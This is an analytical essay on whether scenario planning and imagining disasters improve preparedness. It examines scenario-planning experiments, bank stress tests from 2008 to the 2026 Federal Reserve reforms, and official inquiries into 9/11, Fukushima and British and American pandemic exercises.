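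*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to testing whether imagining the worst leads to safer choices. Participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery whose future was very uncertain. One version presented the uncertainty as scenarios and the other as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of possible futures. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to that group's attention to worst cases.

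This is good evidence that how planners present uncertainty affects whether people choose robust strategies. But the researchers had built the worst cases into the tool, so participants only had to look at them. Taleb's objection to scenarios also applies, because a strategy that survives the worst future in the model may fail in one that is ten times worse.

Bodin and colleagues asked 170 people in ten organisations how they made decisions, before and after scenario projects, and also surveyed 44 people who took no part. The participants reported relying more on intuition afterwards. That is not necessarily an improvement. Intuition that comes from long experience may be good for familiar problems, but the experiments by Hertwig and colleagues suggest that it gives rare events too little weight.

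### The claims made for scenarios in 2026

In their introduction to the California Management Review's 2026 special issue on scenario planning, Chermack and colleagues write of the method's "proven advantages" for strategy, learning and decision-making, and say it can help compensate for overconfidence and narrow thinking. Of the issue's six editors, Schoemaker found that scenarios widened students' ranges, but Shardul Phadnis found no overall change in experts' confidence. The claim that scenarios lead to more flexible strategies has better support because it agrees with the third workshop. Still, "proven" is too strong for a field in which Derbyshire and colleagues called experiments extremely rare in 2023.

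None of the four articles in the issue is a controlled trial. One explains how planners can use intuition, and another combines scenarios with mathematical models of investment and competition. The other two examine what organisations did, and both describe shortcomings. An analysis of public reports from 24 large Australian companies found that many treated climate scenarios as a "box-ticking" exercise, and only some showed concrete changes in investment or strategy.

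The last article concerns NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, and one of its two writers had worked at the agency for more than 30 years. In 2005 the centre's new director asked for a 20-year strategy. A team of people chosen for their unconventional thinking wrote three scenarios, one of which had the centre working closely with commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, built around the destinations they had always planned for. Private companies have since flown astronauts to orbit, so the case shows that an organisation can imagine a future correctly and still dismiss it. According to the article, the exercise planted ideas that later led to new partnerships, but nobody can say whether the centre would have formed them anyway.

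Better evidence would be hard to collect because companies rarely publish their strategies and too many other things affect their results. One study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues note that stronger firms may be more likely to plan this way. Randomly choosing which managers within a company use scenarios does not work well either, because the managers talk to one another.

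A trial that randomly assigned whole companies to use scenario planning or not would need to be very large. Suppose 1,000 companies took part, half of them used scenarios, and each had a 1 percent chance a year of meeting a disaster. After ten years, about 96 would have met one. If scenario planning cut the failure rate among those 96 from 50 to 30 percent, a huge benefit, the trial would have only about an even chance of detecting it. In practice, a pandemic or a financial crisis would strike most of the companies at once, so the trial would provide little more than a single observation.

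Researchers could more easily test Clarke's idea that practice at imagining disasters helps people adapt to one they never imagined. They could train some teams with scenarios and others with ordinary planning exercises, then put all of them through a simulated crisis that none of the scenarios included. The experiments described here end once people have given their opinions or made their choices, before anything has gone wrong.

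## What bank stress tests have caught and missed

Bank stress tests, unlike the experiments, can be compared with real shocks that the banks later go through. Since the financial crisis of 2008, regulators in the United States and Europe have regularly written an imaginary crisis, calculated how much each large bank would lose in it and published the results. This is probably the largest ongoing attempt to imagine crises. A bad result can require a bank to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

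### How a test runs

Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, divide every stress test into four parts: the loans and investments at risk, the scenario, a model that turns the scenario into gains and losses, and a measure of the outcome. All three worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, adjusted for risk, and $12 billion of capital, so its capital ratio is 12 percent. In the stress test's scenario, unemployment rises to 10 percent and house prices fall by 30 percent. The model projects $7 billion of losses and $4 billion of income over the next two years, so capital falls by $3 billion and the ratio drops to 9 percent. If the regulator's minimum is 4.5 percent, the bank passes.

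The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, tested 32 banks this way in its latest annual exercise. The banks lost $708 billion in the scenario, but their combined capital ratio fell only from 12.8 to 11.2 percent because the model also projected substantial income. Whether a bank passes therefore depends on the regulator's estimates of both its income and its losses in a crisis.

### Why the tests before 2008 found so little

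On 19 August 2008 the International Monetary Fund wrote of Iceland's banking system that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". The country's three largest banks collapsed within two months. Borio and colleagues know of no stress test of a whole banking system before the crisis that identified the weaknesses building up. They think the tests did harm by giving policymakers a false sense of security.

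One reason is that the tests had the order of events wrong. A typical scenario began with a deep recession that damaged the banks. But in a sample of 43 banking crises in 30 countries, the crises on average began before output had fallen much, while credit was still growing. Borio and colleagues argue that a fragile financial system breaks under a shock of ordinary size, because banks that lose money sell assets, which pushes prices down and causes more losses. The models mostly left this spiral out, so in them only an enormous shock could cause much damage.

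The starting figures were misleading too. Just before a crisis, profits are high, defaults are few and insurance against defaults is cheap. Borio and colleagues call this the paradox of financial instability, meaning that the system looks strongest when it is most vulnerable.

Harsher scenarios would not necessarily have fixed this. Borio and colleagues reconstructed a test of asset-backed securities (bundles of loans that investors buy in slices with different credit ratings), starting in February 2007. As was common at the time, they treated each slice like a corporate bond with the same rating. They assumed the highest default rates ever recorded for such bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression. For bonds that did not default, they assumed a price fall three times the worst annual loss since 1990. Actual losses were still worse for every rating except AAA, the safest, because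 the securities did not behave like corporate bonds.

Even if a stress test had used a sufficiently severe scenario, bankers might not have believed it. The gap between two interest rates that banks watch had usually been 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, but it rose above 3 points in the crisis. Borio and colleagues question whether anyone would have taken a test that assumed such a gap seriously beforehand.

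In *Macro stress tests and crises*, Alfaro and Drehmann (2009) compared simple stress tests with what happened in many past banking crises. Unless the economy was already weak, the vast majority of scenarios drawn from historical data were milder than the crisis that followed. Alfaro and Drehmann note that the IMF had carefully pointed out the shortcomings of its models. The record may be slightly better than it looks, since nobody would hear about a bank that quietly cut its risks after a bad test and then survived.

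### The American test of 2009

Stress tests did much better once the crisis was under way. In early 2009, US regulators tested 19 of the largest financial firms against a recession deeper than forecasters expected and a further severe fall in house prices. Michael Barr, who was then at the US Treasury and is now a Federal Reserve governor, reports in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that ten of the firms needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital, and that nine of the ten raised it from private investors within six months. Bank shares recovered after the results came out.

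By 2009 the mortgage crisis was already visible, so choosing a scenario was easy and nobody dismissed it as far-fetched. Barr also says government support played a big role in the test's success. Congress had already provided public money for banks that could not raise their own, so a bad result did not mean a bank would collapse. Without that support, publishing the same numbers might have started a run.

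### Dexia and Silicon Valley Bank

In July 2011 the European Banking Authority, the European Union's bank regulator, published test results for 90 banks. Dexia, a French and Belgian lender to local governments, finished the adverse scenario with a capital ratio of 10.4 percent, more than twice the 5 percent pass mark. Three months later it needed a rescue. Belgium bought its Belgian bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of Dexia's borrowing.

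The test had measured capital, but Dexia ran out of funding. It had financed long-term loans with short-term borrowing, and lenders pulled back as they worried about its holdings of Greek and other government bonds. In the test's scenario, borrowing became more expensive but remained available. Taleb and four IMF economists write in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (2012) that tests of funding lagged behind tests of capital partly because regulators saw funding crises as rare and each one as unique.

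Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology firms, failed on 10 March 2023. Its deposits had grown rapidly in 2020 and 2021, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds that paid little interest. When interest rates rose, these bonds lost value. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year loses about a fifth of its price if new bonds pay 4 percent. By the end of 2022 the bank had unrecorded losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, nearly equal to its capital of about $16 billion. After it announced a loss on the sale of other bonds, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

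The Federal Reserve had never included Silicon Valley Bank in its stress test before the bank failed. It had relaxed its rules for banks of that size in 2019, and the bank's first test was due in 2024. An earlier test would probably not have helped. The main US scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had interest rates falling, because central banks usually cut rates in a recession. Falling rates raise bond prices, so the test would have shown gains on the same bonds whose losses led to the bank's failure.

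Rising interest rates are a white swan, or foreseeable risk, and the European Banking Authority included them in its January 2023 stress test scenario. According to the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the bank's internal model showed in 2022 that it was taking more interest rate risk than its own limits allowed, and managers responded by changing the model's assumptions. Better imagination would not have fixed that response, because the model had already identified the risk.

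### What the capital did in 2020

The pandemic tested the capital that banks had built up more than it tested the stress-test scenarios. The Federal Reserve's 2020 scenario, published that February, included no pandemic and had unemployment peaking at 10 percent. Actual US unemployment reached almost 15 percent in April, but the large banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements and kept lending.

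Barr says that large banks have raised their capital ratios from roughly 5 percent to 12 percent or more since the financial crisis, and that stress tests contributed directly. Capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, so a test with the wrong scenario can still leave a bank better prepared. Barth and Schreft recommend this kind of resilience against black swans.

The evidence that banks had enough capital is weaker. Congress spent trillions of dollars supporting households and firms, and the Federal Reserve lent heavily and bought bonds, so most of the loan losses that banks feared never happened. In June 2020 the Federal Reserve also stopped large banks from buying back their shares and capped their dividends, so it was not relying on existing capital alone. Nobody knows how the banks would have coped with 15 percent unemployment and no government help.

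Regulators can also raise bank capital without writing a scenario, by setting a higher minimum. If most of the benefit of stress tests comes from the extra capital, a scenario must help identify which banks need more of it to be worth using.

### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test begins with an outcome, such as the bank's collapse, and works back to what could cause it. The invented bank above, with $12 billion of capital and a minimum of $4.5 billion, falls below the minimum if it loses more than $7.5 billion. It would lose that much if a quarter of a $30 billion portfolio of office loans became worthless, or if $37.5 billion of long-term bonds lost a fifth of their value. It could also fail without any loss on its loans if half its depositors withdrew their money in a day. The managers then consider how each of these could happen and which they can make less likely.

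Starting from a bank's failure and looking for causes avoids some of the trouble with ordinary scenarios, because nobody has to decide in advance how bad the crisis will be. Someone who had done this for Silicon Valley Bank would have come to its bonds fairly quickly. Borio and colleagues add that plausibility doesn't matter when the aim is to find the breaking point. If a bank survives almost anything in the model, they take this as a sign that something is wrong with the model. As a starting point, they pass on the economist Anil Kashyap's suggestion to use banks' own analyses of "death threats".

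Engineers have long tested structures until they break. A reverse stress test similarly starts with a failure and works back to what could cause it, but in 2012 Borio and colleagues knew of no one who had used one to look for threats to a whole financial system. The method resembles a premortem and has the same main weakness, which is that people can work back only to causes they can think of.

### Do losses accelerate?

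Taleb dismissed stress testing in 2008, but his 2012 paper with the IMF economists offers a way to improve it. They describe their approach as a middle course between scrapping financial models and trying to build better ones. It uses the model only to estimate how fast losses grow as the scenario gets worse, not how large they are. Taleb compares this to measuring a child with an inaccurate tape. The height will be wrong, but repeated measurements will still show whether the child is growing.

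The tester runs the chosen scenario, then a slightly milder one and a slightly harsher one, and calculates

H = (f(x + d) + f(x − d)) / 2 − f(x),

where f is the loss, x is the chosen scenario and d is the size of the change. Suppose that the chosen scenario has unemployment of 9 percent, and compare two invented banks.

| Unemployment | Loss at bank A | Loss at bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10 | 10 |
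| 9% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 45 | 30 |
| Average of the two ends | 27.5 | 20 |
| H | 7.5 | 0 |

An ordinary stress test at 9 percent unemployment gives the same result for both banks. But bank A would lose 10 less at 8 percent and 25 more at 10 percent. If those two rates are equally likely, bank A's expected loss rises to 27.5 while bank B's stays the same, even though average unemployment is still 9 percent. When f measures losses, a positive H means that the bank is fragile. When f measures capital, a negative H does.

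One reason losses accelerate in practice is the size of the position. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly built up about €49 billion of bets on share indices. The bank sold them in three days and lost €6.4 billion. Taleb and colleagues argue that ten sales a tenth of the size, spread over weeks or months, would have cost far less in total, because a huge sale drives down the price the seller receives.

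The 2012 paper applies the method to 12 unnamed large US banks. In the main scenario, the economy hardly grows for five years. The researchers then made loan growth, loan losses and income all worse, or all better, by twice their average deviation. The results for two of the banks show why this extra step is useful.

| | Bank 4 | Bank 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in capital ratio in the main scenario | 2.8 points | 15.1 points |
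| Further fall if conditions are worse | 10.9 points | 3.1 points |
| Gain if conditions are better | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |
| H | −3.4 | −0.7 |

Bank 4 looked like one of the safest in the ordinary test, but a moderately worse scenario would have cost it nearly four times as much again. Bank 6 was in far worse shape than Bank 4 in both scenarios, so a supervisor needs to know both how a bank does in the ordinary test and how much more it would lose in a harsher one.

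A serious limit of the method is that H measures acceleration in the model, not in the bank. Borio and colleagues say that most stress-test models assume roughly proportional effects and leave out the spirals that make real losses accelerate. In a strictly proportional model, H would be zero for every bank. Taleb and colleagues say that the method can at least expose a model that needs work, but that it is reliable only if the model always errs in the same direction. H can also miss a sudden jump in losses under more severe conditions. If bank B lost 200 at 11 percent unemployment, H at 9 percent would still be zero. Taleb and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with larger and smaller changes, but concede that there is no obvious point at which to stop.

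### American and European scenarios in 2026

The main US scenario is still a deep recession with falling interest rates.

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in output | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Ten-year government bond yield | Falls 3.3 points to 1.0% | Falls 1.8 points to 2.3% |

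Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, describes the tests in *Reflections on financial stability* (2026) as excellent for "known unknowns", which makes them a tool for grey swans. She says the tests use a scenario modelled on the recession that followed the 2008 crisis and leave out second-round effects such as forced sales. Her colleagues who monitor the financial system as a whole use scenarios that may have no precedent, and she gives "What if AI disappoints?" as an example. They do model second-round effects, but their estimates are rough and no bank's capital depends on them. Unprecedented scenarios are probably harder to use in tests that set binding requirements, because the regulator needs figures it can defend, and those are easiest to produce for a crisis that has already happened.

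The banks' capital ratio fell by 1.6 points in the 2026 test, less than in any of the previous six, when it fell by 1.8 to 2.8 points. Michelle Bowman, who heads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, said in its announcement of the results (2026) that they "underscore the strength of the banking system". Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, wondered whether the tests are stressful enough. The Federal Reserve's explanation for the smaller fall gives that doubt some support. Banks had earned more interest in 2025, and its models project higher income during the crisis when recent income is higher. A good year therefore makes the imagined disaster milder, which is the paradox that Borio and colleagues described.

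The larger dispute is about how much banks should know about the test in advance. Bank associations sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, complaining that its opaque models made capital requirements volatile (Hintze, 2026). In February 2026 the Federal Reserve kept the requirements that depend on the test unchanged until 2027 so that the public could first comment on the models. Barr voted against this because it left banks with outdated requirements (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026).

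On 30 September the Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to approve permanent changes to its stress tests (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite public comment on the scenarios every year and, from 2028, average each bank's results over two years. Bao Yilong (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year, and the more damaging one will count. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements with little effect on their overall level. Bowman and the bank associations argue that openness makes the test more accurate and lets banks plan.

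Barr cast the only vote against. He had warned in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) of an "ossified exercise that will provide illusory comfort". His best evidence comes from the late 2010s, when some banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a recession much like the one in the scenario. The contracts cut the banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but gave little real protection, because replacing them as a real recession approached would have been prohibitively expensive. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice. Barr also points to Fannie Mae, the mortgage company whose weakness Taleb described in 2006. Its supervisory stress test at the time had become formulaic and missed the growing risk.

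Public comment could in principle alert regulators to dangers they have overlooked. But banks, which have the most to gain from commenting, have no reason to point out where a model underestimates their losses. Barr would rather set capital requirements by fixed rules, at a level that makes up the difference, and keep the tests as a flexible way to look for weaknesses under several scenarios.

European practice is already closer to this. The European Banking Authority tests banks every two years and has set no pass mark since 2016, although supervisors use the results when deciding how much capital to ask for. In its 2025 scenario, 64 banks lost €547 billion and their capital ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points, more than twice the fall in the American test of 2026. Banks calculate their own losses under common rules, which gives them some room to be optimistic, and supervisors then challenge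 the figures. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors judged the previous year's shock mild compared with the 2008 crisis.

For 2026 the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, chose a reverse stress test. It asked 110 banks to identify geopolitical events that could cut their own capital ratios by at least 3 percentage points. This leaves no published scenario for banks to buy protection against, and a shipping lender and a mortgage lender should identify different dangers. The result depends on how honestly each bank searches, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that even honest experts underestimate the risks they leave out.

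## Disasters that were imagined, rehearsed or ignored beforehand

A reverse stress test is useful only if somebody acts on the weakness it exposes. Official inquiries into past disasters show whether people do, because investigators can read the old memos to learn who had thought of the danger and what they did about it. Before the September 11 attacks, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the COVID-19 pandemic, officials or engineers had described something close to the event, but most of them did little about it.

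### September 11

The bipartisan 9/11 Commission wrote in 2004 that "the most important failure was one of imagination". It meant that leaders had not grasped how many people al-Qaeda might kill, or how soon. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the report's chapter on what went wrong, describes a suicide hijacking as "imaginable, and imagined", although people often take the quotation to mean that nobody had thought of using airliners as weapons.

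| Date | Who imagined what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | An informant at a US consulate in East Asia described a plot to fly a plane full of explosives into an American city | Intelligence agencies could not corroborate it |
| 1998 | Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists load a stolen jet with explosives and fly it towards Washington | Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but had no mechanism for getting the president's orders |
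| August 1999 | Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among al-Qaeda's options | They judged it unlikely, because dead hijackers cannot bargain for the release of prisoners |
| Before September 2001 | Military planners proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hits the Pentagon | Colleagues dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from the main subject, a war in Korea |

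Richard Clarke's exercise had found a gap that mattered three years later, on September 11. The authorisation to shoot down hijacked planes reached the air defence sector 28 minutes after the last plane had crashed, and nobody passed it on to the pilots. Clarke said his worry about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence reports. Even he underestimated the size of the attack, which killed almost 3,000 people. A week beforehand, he had asked the national security adviser to imagine the day after a strike that had killed "hundreds" of Americans.

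The Commission proposed "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". It had a specific method in mind, which US intelligence analysts had developed after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify signs that would point to the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
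4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least ones that give earlier warning.

Nobody had applied these steps to aircraft. The Commission thought that analysts who took al-Qaeda's point of view would soon have seen that its main difficulty was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. They would then have known to look for suspects taking flying lessons. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Arizona reported that possible terrorists were training there, and in August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at a flight school in Minnesota. The director of central intelligence received a briefing on the arrest headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the warnings the agencies gave.

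This is a better use of imagination than writing a scenario and filing it, because each step gives somebody a task. It works better against human enemies, who have to prepare and so leave traces, than against a new virus. But it still depends on someone picking the right scenario at the first step.

The Commission also listed defences that officials could have adopted without knowing about the plot, such as stronger cockpit doors, longer no-fly lists and different training for air crews. It did not claim that any of them would have worked, because the plotters were flexible. Richard Clarke admitted that his own policy advice would not have prevented the attacks, even if the government had followed it at once.

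Brookings' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, testimony to Congress on the Commission's report, calls for more imagination but warns that security also depends on judgement, police on the beat and a sensible allocation of money. Robin Champ, a former head of strategy at the US Secret Service, asks in HSToday's *Have We Conquered the Failure of Imagination?* whether anyone ever carried out the Commission's advice. She describes the Hamas attack on Israel of October 7, 2023 as another failure of imagination, since Israel had focused on rockets and cyberattacks. The attack looks more like a failure to believe the evidence, because the New York Times reported that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year earlier and thought it beyond the group's abilities.

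### Fukushima and Onagawa

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and stopped nearly all the backup generators, many of which were in basements. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a wave from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. It later raised this figure to 5.7 metres and then, in 2009, to 6.1. But in 2002 a government panel of seismologists had concluded that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including the stretch off Fukushima. When TEPCO's engineers applied this assumption to the plant in 2008, they calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres.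 The company's executives asked a civil engineering society to study the method and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the estimate to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

The Onagawa plant, which belongs to the Tohoku Electric Power Company, was closer to the epicentre and shut down safely.

| | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami expected when planning the plant | 3.1 m | About 3 m |
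| Ground level at the damaged reactors (Fukushima) or the main site (Onagawa) | 10 m | 14.8 m |
| Tsunami in 2011 | 14 to 15 m | About 13 m |
| Result | Three meltdowns | Safe shutdown |

Both companies began with much the same forecast. But Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of Tohoku Electric who advised on the site, insisted on building at almost 15 metres, with a tsunami that struck the region in 869 in mind. The earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by about a metre, so the wave peaked less than a metre below the main site. One of the plant's outside power lines also survived. More than 300 people from the surrounding villages took shelter in the plant's gymnasium.

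Further south, the operator of the Tokai Daini plant had raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres in response to a new tsunami estimate from the local prefecture. The tsunami there reached about 5.4 metres. Workers had not finished sealing the wall, so the plant lost one of its three backup generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool.

Japanese courts have disagreed about what would have prevented the Fukushima accident. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that the state was not liable, because a sea wall designed around the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami that came. A month later the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay about 13 trillion yen, finding that watertight doors and rooms could have prevented the accident. An appeal court overturned that order in 2025, finding that the executives had lacked strong enough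 evidence of a coming tsunami to be at fault.

The Supreme Court's point matters to anyone who plans around a scenario. The engineers had assumed a smaller earthquake in a different place, and a wall designed for that earthquake might have protected the wrong side of the site. Protecting the backup power depends much less on getting such details right. A single air-cooled generator on higher ground kept working at Fukushima and supplied enough power to cool reactors 5 and 6.

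### Paté-Cornell's objection to the excuse

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a professor of engineering at Stanford, argues that people in government and industry use "black swan" and "perfect storm" as excuses for poor planning. *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), Stanford's summary of her research, cites the AIDS virus as one of the very few real black swans, events that nobody could have imagined because nothing like them had happened. Most disasters give warning signs. A perfect storm is a rare combination of events that people have seen separately, so an analyst can estimate its odds even though the combination has never occurred.

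In the engineering method, the analyst lists a system's parts, works out which combinations of failures would bring it down, and estimates the odds of each combination from knowledge of the parts. Paté-Cornell points out that engineers do this because they lack reliable statistics on the whole system, so a lack of data is not a reason to skip the analysis.

The most important step is to look for failures that have a common cause. Suppose a plant has three generators in its basement, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 1 in a million. But if a flood that comes once in 1,000 years would knock out all three, the chance is about 1,000 times higher, and adding a fourth generator in the same basement would hardly change it.

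Paté-Cornell says that Fukushima's designers ignored earthquakes in 869 and 1611 that had produced waves similar to those of 2011. Two such events in the 1,142 years before 2011 is about one every 570 years, which gives a plant that operates for 40 years a 7 percent chance of meeting one. Two events make a poor sample, and the 95 percent range runs from less than 1 percent to about 22 percent. But even the low end implies a yearly rate about twice the international target for existing reactors, which is severe core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. If waves of that size would have flooded the generators, the engineers could have recognized the problem without a precise probability.

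This is a good answer to the claim that rare events cannot be analysed, at least for a machine whose parts engineers understand. Paté-Cornell says the method also works for human error, which she thinks often comes from how an organisation trains and rewards its staff, and for financial failures such as the 2008 crisis. I find this less convincing, because traders and terrorists, unlike pumps, might change their behaviour in response to a published risk estimate. The method also needs a complete list of scenarios, and in the fault-tree experiments even experienced mechanics were poor at noticing what a list left out.

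She and Taleb agree more than her criticism of the term suggests. By his definition, the tsunami was not a black swan for engineers who had calculated a 15.7-metre wave, but it may have been one for the people who lived near the plant, whom nobody had told about the calculation.

### Britain's pandemic exercises

Britain had rehearsed for an epidemic many times before COVID-19, but *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) found that it had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The report covers the years before the virus arrived and is the first from the public inquiry into how the country handled COVID-19, chaired by Heather Hallett, a former judge.

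Government risk assessments used what they called reasonable worst-case scenarios, and only two of these covered infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic, and the other was a new non-influenza infection modelled on the 2003 outbreak of SARS, which is caused by a coronavirus.

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new infection |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
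| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom. That is about 1,000 times the deaths planners had assumed in 2019 for a new infection, and about a quarter of those they had assumed for influenza without countermeasures. They had described a very large disaster and a very small one, but nothing in between. This fits well with Taleb's complaint that one scenario cannot represent events with no typical size.

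The choice of scenario also determined how Britain prepared. Officials assumed that nobody could stop an influenza pandemic, so they planned to treat the sick and handle the dead. They assumed that basic contact tracing would stop the other infection while the outbreak was small, so nobody planned the mass testing, tracing and quarantine that a large coronavirus outbreak would need. The assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS, but the government could not produce it when Hallett asked, and she doubts that it ever existed.

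Exercise Alice, in February 2016, came closest to the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, that began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan for scaling up tests, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some, but not the South Korean paper or the quarantine plan. In January 2020 South Korea, which had built up its laboratories and isolation beds after MERS, quickly found and isolated its first COVID-19 cases.

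In Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, more than 950 people spent three days responding to a simulated influenza pandemic that was already in its seventh week, so they had no chance to practise stopping it. The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

Ministers took this fairly seriously at first. In February 2017 a committee under the prime minister, Theresa May, agreed to study whether asking non-essential workers to stay at home would slow the virus, and to consider more radical measures. But the board that officials set up the next month left both ideas out of its work plan. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and the ministerial committee never met again. Still, officials had drafted an influenza bill that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020.

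Hallett's most telling criticism is that nobody considered the two exercises together. Alice involved a coronavirus and Cygnus a pandemic, but no one in the health department or its public health agency asked how Britain might slow or halt a pandemic of a new disease. This is the kind of combination Paté-Cornell has in mind, because the government already had records of both parts.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, gave the inquiry the best defence of the old approach. She said that nobody can plan for everything, that the unit lacked the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios, and that the system relied on adapting general capabilities to whatever happened. But Britain lacked the relevant capabilities, which weakens her argument. Hallett recommends using several scenarios for each risk and giving less weight to likelihood. The latter is close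 to Lee Clarke's possibilistic thinking and leaves the same problem of setting priorities.

### Crimson Contagion

The United States ran its own rehearsal, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus back from China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The virus infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. The health department's draft report of October 2019 found that federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, that money was short, and that the country could not make enough protective equipment or medicine. All of these problems returned in 2020. The American death toll from Covid-19 passed 586,000 in the spring of 2021.

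Officials had only about three months to act on the draft, so the exercise is weak evidence of whether the government would have learned from it. The same month, an international index of epidemic readiness ranked the United States first and Britain second out of 195 countries. People who relied on the index would have been far more confident in the two countries' readiness than people who had taken part in the exercises.

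### Was COVID-19 a black, grey or white swan?

Several British officials and departments told Hallett's inquiry that the pandemic had been a black swan, but she rejected this. She found that the recent outbreaks of SARS and MERS had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, even at pandemic scale, and that leaving it out of the risk assessments was "a fundamental error". In 2018 the World Health Organization had added "Disease X", an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic, to its list of research priorities.

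Taleb calls the COVID-19 pandemic a white swan, for reasons he had mostly given before it began. Pandemics have recurred throughout history, and he argues that dense air travel makes a fast global one inevitable. In the second edition of *The Black Swan* he warned of a strange, acute virus spreading across the planet. In January 2020 he and two co-authors urged governments to restrict travel while they still knew little about the new virus. He objects to the label "black swan" partly because it gives governments and companies an excuse for failing to prepare, and he cites Singapore's government as one that had a plan.

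There is also a good case for calling the pandemic a grey swan. In 2013 the expert committee that advised Britain on dangerous diseases called a new respiratory infection of this kind "likely", but added that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further, which is almost the definition of a grey swan. Barth and Schreft's label, black swan, fits least well, because so many people had written about the possibility beforehand.

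Much of the disagreement over whether Covid-19 was a black swan comes from describing the event at different levels of detail. A severe pandemic at some point was a white swan, and a coronavirus pandemic within a few years was a grey one. The response is the best candidate for a black swan. Hallett calls the legal order of 23 March 2020 to stay at home "hitherto unimaginable", and no British exercise had rehearsed a lockdown, though ministers had agreed in 2017 to look at a milder version.

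### Exercise Pegasus

Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, according to the Scottish Government (2026). The first was Exercise Pegasus, a national exercise in which ministers took part (NHS England, *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*). It took place on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, with one day each for the emergence, containment and mitigation of a disease (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 4th November 2025*, 2025).

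The imaginary disease in the exercise was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), part of a new pandemic strategy, explains that the planners deliberately chose a disease unlike those behind earlier pandemics so that officials would not simply rehearse COVID-19 again.

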